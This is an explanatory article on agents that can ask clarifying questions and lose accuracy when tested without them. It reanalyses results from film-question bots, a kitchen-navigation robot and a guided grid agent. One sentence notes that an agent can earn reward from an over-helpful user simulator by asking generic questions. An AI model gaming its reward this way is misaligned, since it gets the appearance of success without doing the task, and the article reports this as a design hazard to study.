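# Agents that learn by asking questions and are tested under different rules

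## What can change between training and test for an agent that asks questions?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that takes in information about its situation and chooses what to do next. Some agents can also ask questions while they work. A coding assistant may ask its user which database a new project should run on, and a lost robot may ask for directions. The answerer can be a person, a teacher program or software that simulates a person. An agent's interaction rules are what it may ask, how often it may ask, the penalty for asking, who answers and how reliable the answers are. Developers set these rules when they train an agent, but the rules often differ when they test it or a customer uses it.

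Suppose a user asks a restaurant-booking assistant for somewhere nice near the station for four people, but doesn't mention the date or that one of the four is vegetarian. Throughout training, the assistant could ask about such details. Its developers now test it with questions switched off. The restaurants and the kind of messages are the same as before, but the assistant has to book straight away. It may guess tonight and pick a steakhouse, or it may type its question anyway and book nothing.

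The case is invented, but it resembles one from earlier research. *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016) simulated a booking service in which a bot had to build a database query from four fields: cuisine, location, price range and party size. The user's opening request could include none, some or all of these fields, and the bot had to ask for any that were missing before it sent the query.

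### How the assistant learns

In supervised learning, developers collect inputs paired with the right outputs, and a learning procedure adjusts the program until it produces those outputs. Imitation learning applies this idea to behaviour. The developers record an expert, here a booking clerk, and the program learns to act as she did. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the aims behind them.

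The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a weakness of cloning: training keeps the learner's error low in the situations the expert got into, but once the learner acts for itself, its own earlier actions determine which situations come next, and its error in those may be large. This matters a good deal for agents that ask questions. Suppose an assistant is trained on recordings of a good clerk, who always asks for the date before she opens the booking page. The recordings contain no example of what to do when the page is open and the date is unknown. If questions are switched off, the assistant reaches that situation on its first move.

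In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error instead of from recordings. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to choose the actions that led to higher rewards. Our assistant might get +1 for a booking that suits the user and −1 for one that doesn't. Whichever method the developers use, training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what it has seen so far. The part of the policy that determines whether, when and what to ask is called the asking policy.

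The booking assistant needs an asking policy because it can't see everything that matters. Researchers call this partial observability, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a classic account of it. In its framework, the world is in some state, and the agent receives only an observation that depends on that state. Its example is a robot that is almost sure it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor of an office building. Such an agent does best to keep a probability for every possible state and update these probabilities after each action and observation. For the booking assistant, the hidden state is what the user wants, including the date of the booking and her friends' diets. After reading her message, the assistant might put the chance of a vegetarian in the party at 30 percent.

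### A question is one more action

Kaelbling and colleagues treat asking a question as an action like any other. Asking for directions changes what a robot knows, but it also uses up time or energy, as rolling forward does. Rolling forward can also give the robot information, if it hits a wall.

In the tiger problem, a standard exercise in this field, an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. In the version in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012), opening the tiger's door earns −10 and opening the other earns 6, so a blind choice averages −2. Listening earns −1, doesn't move the tiger, and gives an unreliable hint about where it is. The hint is useful only if the agent's choice of door can depend on it. When the planner has to fix every step in advance, the best plan is to keep listening and never open a door, because −1 is better than −2.

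Recent work on language models uses the same framework. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) treats the user's true intent as the hidden state and lets the agent think, ask for clarification, or answer and finish. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to find out what a user wants before a longer research job starts. The hidden state is again the user's full intent, but every action is a question, so the agent learns what to ask and never has to decide whether to ask.

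Whether an agent should ask a question depends on the penalty for asking. In *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a bot that answered a teacher's questions about films and could first ask a question of its own. The bot earned +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Asking subtracted a fixed penalty, which the researchers varied between 0 and 2 and interpreted as the teacher's patience.

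A little arithmetic shows what such a scheme rewards. Let *e* be the chance that the agent gets the task wrong if it acts at once, ε the chance that it gets it wrong after hearing a reply, and *c* the asking cost. Acting at once earns 1 − 2*e* on average, and asking first earns 1 − 2ε − *c*. Asking therefore pays when

*e* > ε + *c*/2.

At a cost of 2, even a reply that turned certain failure into certain success would only break even. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that store their users' preferences, derives the same rule with the cost κ measured in mistakes: ask when *e* > κ + ε. Its proof assumes that the answerer errs at the same rate in every situation. Real people may not, so the rule is best used as a guide to which factors matter.

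The numbers in this version of the restaurant example are invented. The assistant would get the diet wrong 30 percent of the time if it guessed. The user's reply would mislead it 5 percent of the time, and asking a question is a tenth as bad as a botched booking. Since 0.30 is more than 0.10 + 0.05, the assistant should ask.

### What may differ at test time

Most machine learning assumes that test data comes from the same source as training data. Distribution shift occurs when that assumption fails. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines two common forms. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right output for any input stays the same, as when the assistant receives many more requests for large parties. Under concept shift, the right output for the same input changes, as when "dinner time" means a different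 hour in Madrid than in Oslo.

More can change between training and test when an agent acts. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five things that can shift: the starting state, how the state appears to the agent, the machinery that carries out the policy, how the world responds to actions, and the reward. They argue that a claim of robustness should name the changes tested, since coping with one doesn't show that the agent can cope with the others.

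This list doesn't quite fit agents that ask questions, because it has no separate entry for the set of possible actions, which a ban on questions alters. The user's replies are also hard to place. *IntentRL* counts them as the world's response, whereas Kaelbling and colleagues would describe what a question reveals as part of observation. It is easier to start from the interaction rules and say whether each change alters the agent's inputs, its possible actions or its reward.

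Questions may become unavailable, as in the restaurant case. This is an ordinary setting in current products. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents a tool that Claude uses to ask users clarifying questions. A developer who restricts the agent to a list of tools that omits this one removes the action. Helper agents that Claude starts for part of a job don't have the tool either. In a mode called "dontAsk", according to Anthropic, the software denies the call, so the agent can still try to ask but gets a refusal instead of information. Either way, the agent's inputs also change because it receives no answers, while the reward for a good booking stays the same.

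Questions may instead be limited or penalized more heavily. A question budget caps the number of questions in one task, and an interaction budget caps turns of every kind, including questions. Both change the possible actions, because the agent can no longer ask once the budget is used up. A higher penalty changes only the reward. If the penalty for a question rises to 0.30 of the loss from a botched booking, the assistant should stop asking about diet, because the expected loss is 0.30 if it doesn't ask and 0.30 + 0.05 if it does. The user's message is the same as before, so an agent trained with the old penalty can't detect the new one unless its designers include the penalty in its inputs. Penalties can also take forms other than a set amount per question. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) scores its agent under many penalty settings, which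 include a penalty for every word it generates.

The answerer may change. Many developers train agents with a user simulator, a program that plays the human user and is now usually a language model. Simulators differ in how much they reveal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a strict one, which reveals task details only when the question is specific and relevant, because an agent can earn its reward from an over-helpful simulator by asking generic questions. An assistant that learned to ask "Anything else I should know?" would get everything from a lenient simulator but nothing from the strict one. Only the agent's inputs change here, but this can alter which questions are worth asking, and whether any are. If replies misled the assistant 25 percent of the time, asking about diet would no longer be worthwhile, even with the original penalty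 for asking.

The tasks or the environment may change while the rules for asking stay the same. To test this, Bordes and colleagues split the cuisines and locations in half and built two databases of 600 restaurants each, with no restaurant, cuisine or location in common. The training dialogues came from one database and a separate set of test dialogues came from the other. The bot still had to ask for the same four fields, but about places that hadn't appeared in its training dialogues. A change of this kind alters the inputs, and a bigger one, such as from restaurants to trains, can also bring new actions and a new reward. A change in environment can also affect when the agent should ask. In a town where only 8 percent of parties include a vegetarian, an old habit of asking about diet becomes over-asking, which means asking when the answer isn't useful enough to justify the question. An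 assistant trained in that town and moved to a more vegetarian one would make the opposite error, under-asking.

Finally, the learner may have chosen its own training questions, meaning practice items, but be unable to choose the test questions. Suppose a human grader will judge a thousand practice bookings, and the assistant chooses which ones. It picks the requests it is least sure of, such as a party of eleven with three allergies. The test then consists of ordinary dinners for two. Only the mix of requests differs; the actions, the reward and the right response to any given request are the same. On Wibowo and colleagues' list, this is a shift in the starting state, since every booking begins with a request and the test draws requests differently from training.

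### Questions for now and questions for later

The effect of a rule change also depends on what the agent asks. The answer to "Which evening?" helps only with the current booking, while the answer to "When you write 'the usual place', which restaurant do you mean?" also helps with every later booking that mentions the usual place, provided that the assistant stores it. If the developers then switch questions off, the assistant can still use what it learned about the usual place, but it can't get the evening of a new booking from earlier answers.

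Li and colleagues built tasks of both kinds. In some, the teacher's question contained spelling mistakes that the bot had never seen, and the bot could ask what the teacher meant before answering. In others, the bot's store of film facts was incomplete. The bot asked for the missing answer, and the teacher supplied it, asked unrelated questions, and later repeated the original one. The answer lasted only for that conversation, so the learning was modest, but the bot did have to remember the fact and connect it to the others it held.

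### Training rules against test rules

Researchers test the effect of a change of rules by training several versions of an agent under different rules and giving each version every test. The smallest such experiment has two versions and two tests, which make four combinations. Li and colleagues compared these combinations to students and exams, and the table adapts their comparisons.

| | Test without questions | Test with questions |
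|---|---|---|
| **Training without questions** | Matched: the teacher takes no questions in class or in the exam | Mismatched: a student who never asked in class asks about everything in the exam |
| **Training with questions** | Mismatched: a student who could ask in class must sit the exam alone | Matched: the student can ask in both |

A matched test has the same interaction rules as training, and a mismatched test has different ones. The restaurant assistant is in the lower left cell. Its score alone means little, since a low one could come from the missing answers or from habits it formed in training. It is more useful to compare that score with the one in the cell above, where another assistant takes the same test without answers but also trained without them. Comparing scores along a row is less informative about training, because the test is easier when answers are available.

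The full design of Li and colleagues has nine cells for each task. It adds a training set in which the bot asked half of the time and a test in which the bot had to choose the right question from a list of candidates. Even in the matched cells, training and test differ somewhat. Where a question could be irrelevant, the training dialogues contained a relevant one only half of the time, while the standard test with questions always supplied a relevant one. In all nine cells, a script determined whether the bot asked. The bot decided for itself only in separate reinforcement-learning experiments, where it could ask at most once per dialogue and was penalized for asking.

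## What happens when an agent trained with questions is tested without them?

In two experiments, an agent could ask questions in training but not in the test. One agent was a chatbot that answered questions about films, and the other was a simulated robot that looked for objects in kitchens. Both generally did worse in the test than similar agents that had never been able to ask. The better version of the chatbot scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower on the tasks where a difference could show, and the robot scored about 30 points lower in kitchens it knew.

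### The film bot's nine tasks

Li and colleagues took their questions from WikiMovies, a collection of roughly 100,000 questions about films. Each dialogue gave the bot facts from a film database, a question from the teacher, and five unrelated questions with their answers, so the bot had to find the teacher's help among ten irrelevant sentences.

In Tasks 1 and 2, the teacher's question contained misspelled words. In Tasks 3 and 4, the bot had all the facts it needed but had to work out which one mattered. In Tasks 5 to 9, the researchers hid facts: everything about the person or film in the question (Task 5), everything about the answer (Task 6), every fact of the relevant type, such as who starred in what (Task 7), the one fact that linked the question to its answer (Task 8), or all of these (Task 9).

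A dialogue from Task 1 shows how asking a question could help the bot. The bot has three facts: Tom Hanks directed *Larry Crowne*, Hanks starred in *Forrest Gump* with Robin Wright and Gary Sinise, and Robert Zemeckis directed *Forrest Gump*. The teacher asks, "Which movvie did Tom Hanks sttar in?" The bot has never seen these misspellings, because the researchers misspelled words differently in the training and test sets. The most useful thing it can recognize is Hanks's name, which is connected to both films. In the version without questions, the bot answers *Larry Crowne* and the teacher says it is wrong. In the version with questions, the bot first asks, "What do you mean?" The teacher explains that she wants a film Hanks appeared in and repeats her original question, misspellings included, and the bot answers *Forrest Gump*.

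The bot's question depended on the task. In Task 2, it suggested a correctly spelled version of the teacher's question, and the teacher accepted or rejected it. In Task 3, it asked for a hint, and the teacher pointed to the relevant fact. In Task 4, it named a fact and asked if that was the relevant one. In Tasks 5 to 9, it asked for the missing answer.

The bots from the three training sets are called the never-asker, the always-asker and the half-asker here. All three learned by imitating a scripted bot that gave the right final answer only half the time. They copied its right answers and ignored the dialogues that ended in a wrong one.

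Each bot was a memory network, a small neural network that compares the teacher's question with every stored fact and earlier sentence and gives the most weight to the closest matches. It did this three times, then chose its answer from the words in its memory. Li and colleagues tried a plain version and a better one, which represented each word partly by the words around it. This helps with a word like "sttar" because the surrounding words are familiar.

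### What the bots lost

The table gives the percentage of right answers for the better version of the network.

| Task | Never-asker, test without questions | Always-asker, test without questions | Half-asker, test without questions | Never-asker, test with questions | Always-asker, test with questions | Half-asker, test with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misspelling: ask what the teacher means | 75.4 | 64.0 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 84.6 |
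| 2. Misspelling: suggest a correct version | 74.2 | 64.3 | 74.0 | 68.4 | 80.7 | 78.9 |
| 3. Ask for the relevant fact | 88.3 | 71.6 | 87.0 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| 4. Ask if a fact is relevant | 88.8 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 95.9 | 98.7 | 98.5 |
| 5. Subject of the question hidden | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 22.4 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| 6. Answer hidden | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 12.0 | 88.5 | 85.2 |
| 7. Type of fact hidden | 24.1 | 14.3 | 21.6 | 30.1 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
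| 8. Linking fact hidden | 33.9 | 15.4 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| 9. All of these hidden | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 5.8 | 90.8 | 90.3 |

On Task 3, the always-asker got 98.5 percent right with the teacher's hint and 71.6 percent without it. The never-asker got 88.3 percent without a hint. The 16.7-point gap between the two bots' scores without a hint is the mismatch loss, which is how much worse an agent does under the test's rules than a comparable agent trained under those rules.

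On Task 3, an agent trained and tested with questions scored 98.5, while one trained and tested without them scored 88.3, so the hints added 10.2 points. Training the bot to rely on hints and then removing them lowered its score by more than that. Li and colleagues compare the bot that always asked to a student who has become dependent on the teacher's help. The script made the bot answer at once, so it wasted no turns on forbidden questions, and the whole loss came from worse answers.

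The always-asker also trailed the never-asker on Tasks 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8, by 3.6 to 18.5 points. With the plain network, it trailed on the same six tasks, but by different amounts. On Task 4, for instance, the gap was 3.6 points with the better network and 19.9 with the plain one. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Tasks 5, 6 and 9 can't show a mismatch loss, because every bot got less than 1 percent right when tested without questions, however it had been trained. In Tasks 6 and 9, the researchers had hidden every fact that contained the answer, and the bot could only answer with words in its memory. In Task 5, the answer might still be in its memory, but nothing connected it to the person in the question. When the always-asker could ask, it got between 63.9 and 90.8 percent right on these tasks. A benchmark made up only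 of such tasks would show that replies to the bot's questions help a great deal, but not whether losing them had made the bot worse than one that never had them.

The half-asker lost very little accuracy. On Task 3, it got 87.0 percent without a hint, 1.3 points behind the never-asker, and 98.5 percent with one, level with the always-asker. Its largest deficit without questions was 4.1 points, on Task 8. Training on both kinds of dialogue lowered accuracy more with the plain network, where the half-asker was 7.4 points behind the always-asker on Task 3 when questions were available.

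In these tests the script also supplied the right question. Li and colleagues checked whether the bot could choose its own question in Tasks 2 and 4, using the plain network. On Task 2, the always-asker got 38.2 percent right when it chose from a list of candidates, about the same as when it was given the right question (37.3 percent). The never-asker got 34.0 percent without asking. On Task 4, the always-asker got 48.0 percent when it chose its own question and 54.0 percent when it was given the right one. The researchers conclude that choosing a question is better than not asking. This is true for the always-asker on both tasks, since it got only 28.3 percent on Task 4 when it couldn't ask. But the never-asker got 48.2 percent on Task 4 without asking, about the same as the always-asker got by choosing its own question.

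### Two mistakes in the published account

The discussion in the original paper reverses one of its comparisons. Li and colleagues name the training sets TrainQA (the bot only answers), TrainAQ (it asks first) and TrainMix, and they name the tests in the same way. They describe TrainQA+TestAQ as the combination in which the bot could ask questions during training but not during the test. By their own definitions, that bot trained without questions and was tested with them. It scored 94.7 percent on Task 3, while the bot that could ask only during training (TrainAQ+TestQA) scored 71.6 percent. A reader who relied on the description would take the higher score as evidence that practice with a teacher helps even after the teacher leaves. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a thesis that includes the same experiment, repeats the mistake.

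The paper also claims that this combination did worse on each of Tasks 1 to 4 than training and testing without questions. With the better network, this is true for the two misspelling tasks but not for Tasks 3 and 4, where hints improved the never-asker's score by 6.4 and 7.1 points. The claim is true for the plain network, whose never-asker did worse with help on all four tasks and fell from 46.2 to 34.4 percent on Task 3. So help that an agent hasn't trained with can improve its answers or make them worse, depending on the network.

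Li and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and reported only the best result. This favors bots whose results vary a lot between runs, and the paper doesn't report that variation. The test set contained about 9,700 examples, so the chance selection of questions could shift a score by roughly one point in either direction. It would be surprising if these two effects produced the 16.7-point gap on Task 3, but they could easily produce the 1.3-point gap between the never-asker and the half-asker.

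### When each question had a price

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, where the bot decided for itself whether to ask, one network made that decision and others produced the final answer. Training made choices more likely when they led to more reward than a separate network had predicted. Li and colleagues got better results when they trained only the answers for the first half of training and waited until the second half to train the decision to ask.

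The experiments compared three kinds of student. The good student received correctly spelled questions and a complete set of facts. The poor student always had the problem that defined the task, and the medium student had it in half of the dialogues. On Task 2, the good student didn't need to ask because it could already read the question. The poor student always asked when the penalty for asking was low, and asked less often as the penalty rose. Good students stopped asking at lower penalties than the other two, who had more to gain from a reply. As the poor and medium students asked less, their accuracy fell.

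The prices that mattered differed greatly between tasks. In the plots, Li and colleagues vary the cost from 0 to 0.30 for Task 2 and from 0 to 3.0 for Task 6, although their text gives a range of 0 to 2. The rule for when asking pays suggests why the ranges are so far apart. In terms of the asking cost *c* and the error rates *e* without a reply and ε with one, it is

*c* < 2(*e* − ε).

The supervised bots' results provide rough values for both error rates. On Task 2, the never-asker was wrong 25.8 percent of the time without a question and the always-asker 19.3 percent of the time after one, so a question was worth at most about 0.13. On Task 6, the error rates were over 99 percent without a question and 11.5 percent after one, so the limit was about 1.75. These limits are approximate because the reinforcement-learning bots were separate networks with their own error rates. Li and colleagues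 report no run in which the penalty for asking changed between training and test.

### Human teachers

Because the scripted teacher used a small stock of sentences and real people vary their wording more, Li and colleagues repeated Tasks 4 and 8 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The workers wrote the teacher's questions and the replies to the bot, while the bot's questions kept their fixed wording. In one dialogue, a worker asked for a film that Joshua Close had written, and the bot asked about the cast of *In Their Skin*. The worker replied that the question was about the writer, not the actors. For each task, the researchers collected about 10,000 dialogues for training and 2,500 for testing.

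The always-asker again scored lower than the never-asker when both were tested without questions. On Task 8, where the linking fact was hidden, the always-asker got 79.7 percent right with questions but only 13.7 percent without, while the never-asker got 30.8 percent without. On Task 4, the always-asker got 77.4 percent with questions and 67.9 percent without, compared with 71.2 percent for the never-asker. The 3.3-point gap between the two agents on Task 4 is weak evidence on its own, because these scores are also the best of ten runs and the test set is smaller.

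Li and colleagues also trained bots on a combination of human and simulated dialogues and tested them on the human ones. The extra data raised most scores and reduced the mismatch loss on Task 8 from 17.1 to 11.7 points. When the plain network was trained on the combined data and tested on Task 8 without questions, the always-asker scored 15.0 percent and the never-asker 12.8 percent. This contradicts the paper's general statement that training with questions and testing without them gives the worst results, although both scores are so low that the difference has little practical meaning.

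### A robot that could ask what it was looking at

The film bot gave one answer per dialogue, and a script decided when it asked. In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated robot that made hundreds of decisions in a row and chose when to ask. It had to find an object, such as an apple, in a kitchen, and could turn, tilt its view, move forward 25 centimetres, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the object with the object in view. If it stopped anywhere else, or used up its 500 steps, it failed.

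Some of the robots could also ask for help, in effect asking whether the object was in view. The reply was an image that marked the pixels the object occupied in the robot's current view, or a blank image if the object wasn't there. The replies never included directions, so the robot still had to explore. It earned 10 points for success and lost 0.01 for every step, whether it used that step to ask for help or to turn left.

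The researchers trained the robots in ten kitchens with five kinds of object: apples, bowls, potatoes, soap bottles and dish sponges. They reserved five other kitchens and two other kinds of object, cups and bread, for the tests. They moved the objects around in every episode so that a robot couldn't memorize where each one was.

In familiar kitchens with familiar objects, a robot trained and tested without a teacher succeeded in 35.2 percent of episodes. A robot that had a teacher in every training episode succeeded in 70.9 percent when the teacher was also there for the test. Without the teacher, the second robot succeeded in only 5 percent of all test episodes. The first robot did better than that even in the hardest condition, a new object in a new kitchen, where it succeeded in 11.9 percent of episodes.

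Zhang and colleagues also tested the always-helped robot with a teacher whose replies contained errors, and its success rate fell by 12.4 points on average. The robot did far better with a teacher who made mistakes than with no teacher. It had never trained without a teacher, just as the always-asker had never trained on a dialogue without a reply.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the robot relied too much on feedback. It certainly asked a lot: with the teacher present, 34.9 percent of its actions in familiar kitchens with familiar objects were questions. To judge how useful these were, the researchers gave every position *p* where the object might be a likelihood Φ(*p*), starting at 1 and falling as the robot saw more of the room. They estimated its remaining uncertainty as

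λ = Σ Φ(*p*) − max Φ(*p*),

which is zero when only one position is left. By this measure, 57.8 percent of its questions came after its uncertainty had dropped below a tenth of the starting value. The measure assumes that the robot remembers everything it has seen, so it probably exaggerates the waste. The robot did learn not to ask twice in a row, which would have told it nothing new. All of these counts come from episodes with the teacher present, so they don't reveal whether the robot kept asking after the teacher had gone or failed in some other way.

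### The part-time teacher

Zhang and colleagues also trained two robots with a teacher who was present in 25 percent of episodes for one robot and 75 percent for the other. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Robot and test | Familiar kitchen and object | New object | New kitchen | New kitchen and object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never helped, teacher absent | 35.2 | 13.0 | 18.6 | 11.9 |
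| Helped in 25% of episodes, teacher absent | 40.6 | 13.3 | 23.1 | 7.9 |
| Helped in 75% of episodes, teacher absent | 33.9 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 6.7 |
| Always helped, teacher present | 70.9 | 37.0 | 71.4 | 26.3 |
| Helped in 25% of episodes, teacher present | 51.6 | 15.1 | 35.7 | 18.6 |
| Helped in 75% of episodes, teacher present | 72.1 | 24.8 | 50.1 | 8.6 |

When tested without the teacher, both robots that had been helped only part of the time did about as well as the one that had never been helped, and sometimes better. Their worst result was with a new object in a new kitchen, where they were 4.0 and 5.2 points behind the never-helped robot but still did much better than a robot that failed 95 percent of the time.

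With the teacher present, the results depend heavily on the condition. In familiar surroundings, the robot with the 75 percent teacher did slightly better than the always-helped robot, 72.1 against 70.9 percent. According to the paper's text, however, both robots with part-time teachers trailed the always-helped robot by at least 7.7 points. In new kitchens, the robot with the 75 percent teacher was 21.3 points behind the always-helped robot. In new kitchens with a new object, it succeeded in only 8.6 percent of episodes, fewer than the robot that had never had a teacher. The robot with the 25 percent teacher could still work without a teacher but made less use of help. With new objects in familiar kitchens, a teacher raised its success rate from 13.3 to only 15.1 percent.

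The small differences in this table should be read with caution. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 test episodes in each kitchen, but they give a single figure for each robot and no spread across training runs. They also report a second score that gives less credit for a success when the robot took a longer path than necessary. This score can't be higher than the success rate. Yet for the robot with the 25 percent teacher, tested alone on new objects, the score is 18.5 percent and the success rate is 13.3 percent, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. A short follow-up, *Robustness of Utilizing Feedback in Embodied Visual Navigation* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), prints the same two figures.

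Besides letting the part-time robots practise without a teacher, Zhang and colleagues gave them an input that showed whether the teacher was present, so they could learn one way of searching for each case and switch between them. A robot in a real home might have to discover that nobody is there to answer. Every part-time robot in the experiment had this input, so the results can't separate the benefit of practising alone from the benefit of knowing when help is available.

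## Why can losing questions cost more than the missing answers?

When the film bot and the kitchen robot could no longer ask questions, they lost more than the answers, because they did worse alone than similar agents that had never had help. Simple algebra can separate this extra loss from the loss of the answers.

Let A(with, without) be the accuracy of an agent that trained with questions and takes the test without them, and name the other combinations of training and test in the same way. When this agent loses its questions, its accuracy drops by A(with, with) − A(with, without). Subtracting A(without, without) from the drop and adding it back gives

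A(with, with) − A(with, without) = [A(with, with) − A(without, without)] + [A(without, without) − A(with, without)].

The first bracket is the value of the answers, and the second is the mismatch loss. Of the 26.9-point drop on Task 3, where the film bot could ask for the relevant fact, 10.2 points were the value of the answers and 16.7 were the mismatch loss. Of the robot's 66.1-point drop in familiar kitchens with familiar objects, 35.7 points were the value of the answers and 30.4 were the mismatch loss.

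The table applies the same split to the other results from Li and colleagues (with their better network) and from Zhang and colleagues. Figures are in percentage points, except in the last column, which gives the mismatch loss as a share of the unaided agent's performance.

| Test | Whole drop | Value of the answers | Mismatch loss | Share of the unaided agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film bot, Task 1 | 24.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 | 15% |
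| Film bot, Task 2 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 13% |
| Film bot, Task 3 | 26.9 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 19% |
| Film bot, Task 4 | 13.5 | 9.9 | 3.6 | 4% |
| Film bot, Task 7 | 75.0 | 65.2 | 9.8 | 41% |
| Film bot, Task 8 | 73.0 | 54.5 | 18.5 | 55% |
| Robot, familiar kitchen and object | 66.1 | 35.7 | 30.4 | 86% |
| Robot, new object | 36.7 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 98% |
| Robot, new kitchen | 70.1 | 52.8 | 17.3 | 93% |
| Robot, new kitchen and object | 26.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 100% |

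On Tasks 2 and 3, the bot lost more accuracy from the mismatch than from the missing answers. The last column matters because the mismatch loss can't exceed the unaided agent's score, since accuracy can't fall below zero. The robot's mismatch loss in percentage points was smallest with a new object in a new kitchen. But the never-helped robot succeeded in only 11.9 percent of those episodes, and the always-helped robot succeeded in none when tested without help.

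This limit is also why Tasks 5, 6 and 9 couldn't show a mismatch loss. On Task 6, the split assigns the whole drop of about 88 points to the missing answers, and would do so even if training with questions had ruined the bot's ability to answer alone. Checking for that damage would require a test on questions a bot can answer without help.

### What the split assumes

The equation holds for any three numbers, but the second bracket measures the harm done by training under the wrong rules only if the two agents are alike in every other way. That assumption is reasonable for the film bots, which shared a network design and a collection of questions. It is less safe for the robots, which each trained for 10 million steps, because every question used up a step. The always-helped robot spent about a third of its steps on questions when its developers tested it with the teacher. If it did the same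 for much of its training, it had less practice at moving around a kitchen, which may account for some of the 30.4 points.

The effect of the answers also depends on which bot receives them. On Task 3, getting hints raised the never-asker's accuracy by 6.4 points, while losing them lowered the always-asker's by 26.9 points. The hints therefore made about four times as much difference to the bot that had trained with them. The first bracket combines what the answers contribute during the test with what the bot learned about using them.

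### Unfamiliar inputs

The simplest explanation for a mismatch loss is that the agent's inputs in testing differ from those in training. In training, the always-asker's memory always included its question and the teacher's reply, so the network learned to weigh the sentences in memory with that reply among them. When the reply is missing, the same weighting may favor the wrong fact.

The best evidence comes from the opposite change, in which a bot that never asked questions in training receives replies at test time. Its accuracy fell by 2.8 points on Task 1, 5.8 on Task 2 and 8.8 on Task 8. It still had all the information it had before, and on Task 8 the reply even contained the answer. A bot that ignored the reply would have kept its old score, so an unfamiliar input can lower accuracy by itself. Li and colleagues explain the result the same way. The 2.8-point loss is small for a comparison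 between the best of ten runs, but the other two are harder to dismiss.

This doesn't show how much of the always-asker's loss has the same cause. The always-asker may also have failed to learn something that the never-asker had to learn.

### Skills that the help made unnecessary

In *Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication*, Kolb, Lang and colleagues (2019) tracked throughout training how well an agent could work alone. The agent had to carry out instructions such as "Go to the purple ball" on a small grid, but could see only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. It learned by imitating an expert program. Before each move, it could request one of nine messages from another program, the guide. The meanings of these messages had emerged during the guide's own training, hence the term "emergent communication".

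The guide had the same view and instruction as the agent, so its messages contained nothing the agent couldn't, in principle, have worked out for itself. This makes the experiment unusually useful here, because the film bot's and kitchen robot's teachers both supplied facts from outside.

A switch in the network determined whether the agent received a message. Every request added 0.3 to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, but the researchers set the switch so that the agent always asked at first. At each stage of training, they forced the switch on and then off and counted how often the agent chose the expert's move.

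For about the first ten epochs, or rounds of training, the agent asked before every move. Its accuracy with guidance rose steeply, while its accuracy without guidance hardly changed. Then it began to ask less because of the penalty, and its accuracy without guidance rose and eventually caught up. This change temporarily lowered its success rate between about epochs 10 and 30, which didn't happen to an agent that always had guidance or to one that never did. After that, the agent succeeded almost every time, and from epoch 50 it made about 80 percent of its moves without asking.

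The start was probably flat because the message already identified the right move. The agent made few errors while it followed the guide, so training had little to correct in how it read the grid. Once it had to move without messages, its errors in reading the grid appeared and training could reduce them.

Kolb and colleagues also compared the agent's loss with and without guidance, separately for the moments when it asked and the moments when it didn't. They measured the part of the loss that grows as the agent gives a lower probability to the expert's move. This loss fell quickly after epoch 10 when the agent chose not to ask. At the moments when it did ask, removing the guidance made the loss larger, and for a while this difference grew. It could have grown without the agent forgetting anything, because the agent had stopped asking in easy situations and the ones where it still asked were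 harder on average.

Some of the agent's early failure without guidance could also come from an unfamiliar input. With the switch off, its network received a row of zeros in place of the message, and it hadn't trained on those zeros during the first ten epochs. The agent needed roughly 25 epochs to catch up fully, which suggests that it had to learn a skill and not just get used to a new input, but the experiment doesn't test this directly. By the end of training, however, the agent did better without guidance than with it in many runs. Kolb and colleagues suspect that the messages had become rare enough to confuse it.

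The kitchen robot may also have failed to learn to pick out objects, such as an apple on a cluttered counter, because its teacher marked the target object's pixels in its view. With the teacher present, this always-helped robot did as well in new kitchens as in familiar ones, while the never-helped robot's success rate fell by almost half. That would make sense if the always-helped robot paid attention to the marks and little to the room. But its success rate fell by almost half with new objects, which the teacher marked just as clearly, so it can't have relied on the marks alone.

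### One error leads to another

The film bot gave a single answer, but the kitchen robot could take up to 500 steps, and each one affected what it saw next. In a long task, a small weakness can have a larger effect because an early error puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get for imitation learning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result. Suppose a task takes *T* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert gets into, the learner picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of ε. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

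*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε.

The chance that the learner departs from the expert at some point in the task is at most *T*ε. After its first wrong action, the learner may be in situations that none of the expert's recordings cover. In the worst case, it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, which adds at most *T*. The expected added cost is therefore at most *T*ε times *T*, or *T*²ε.

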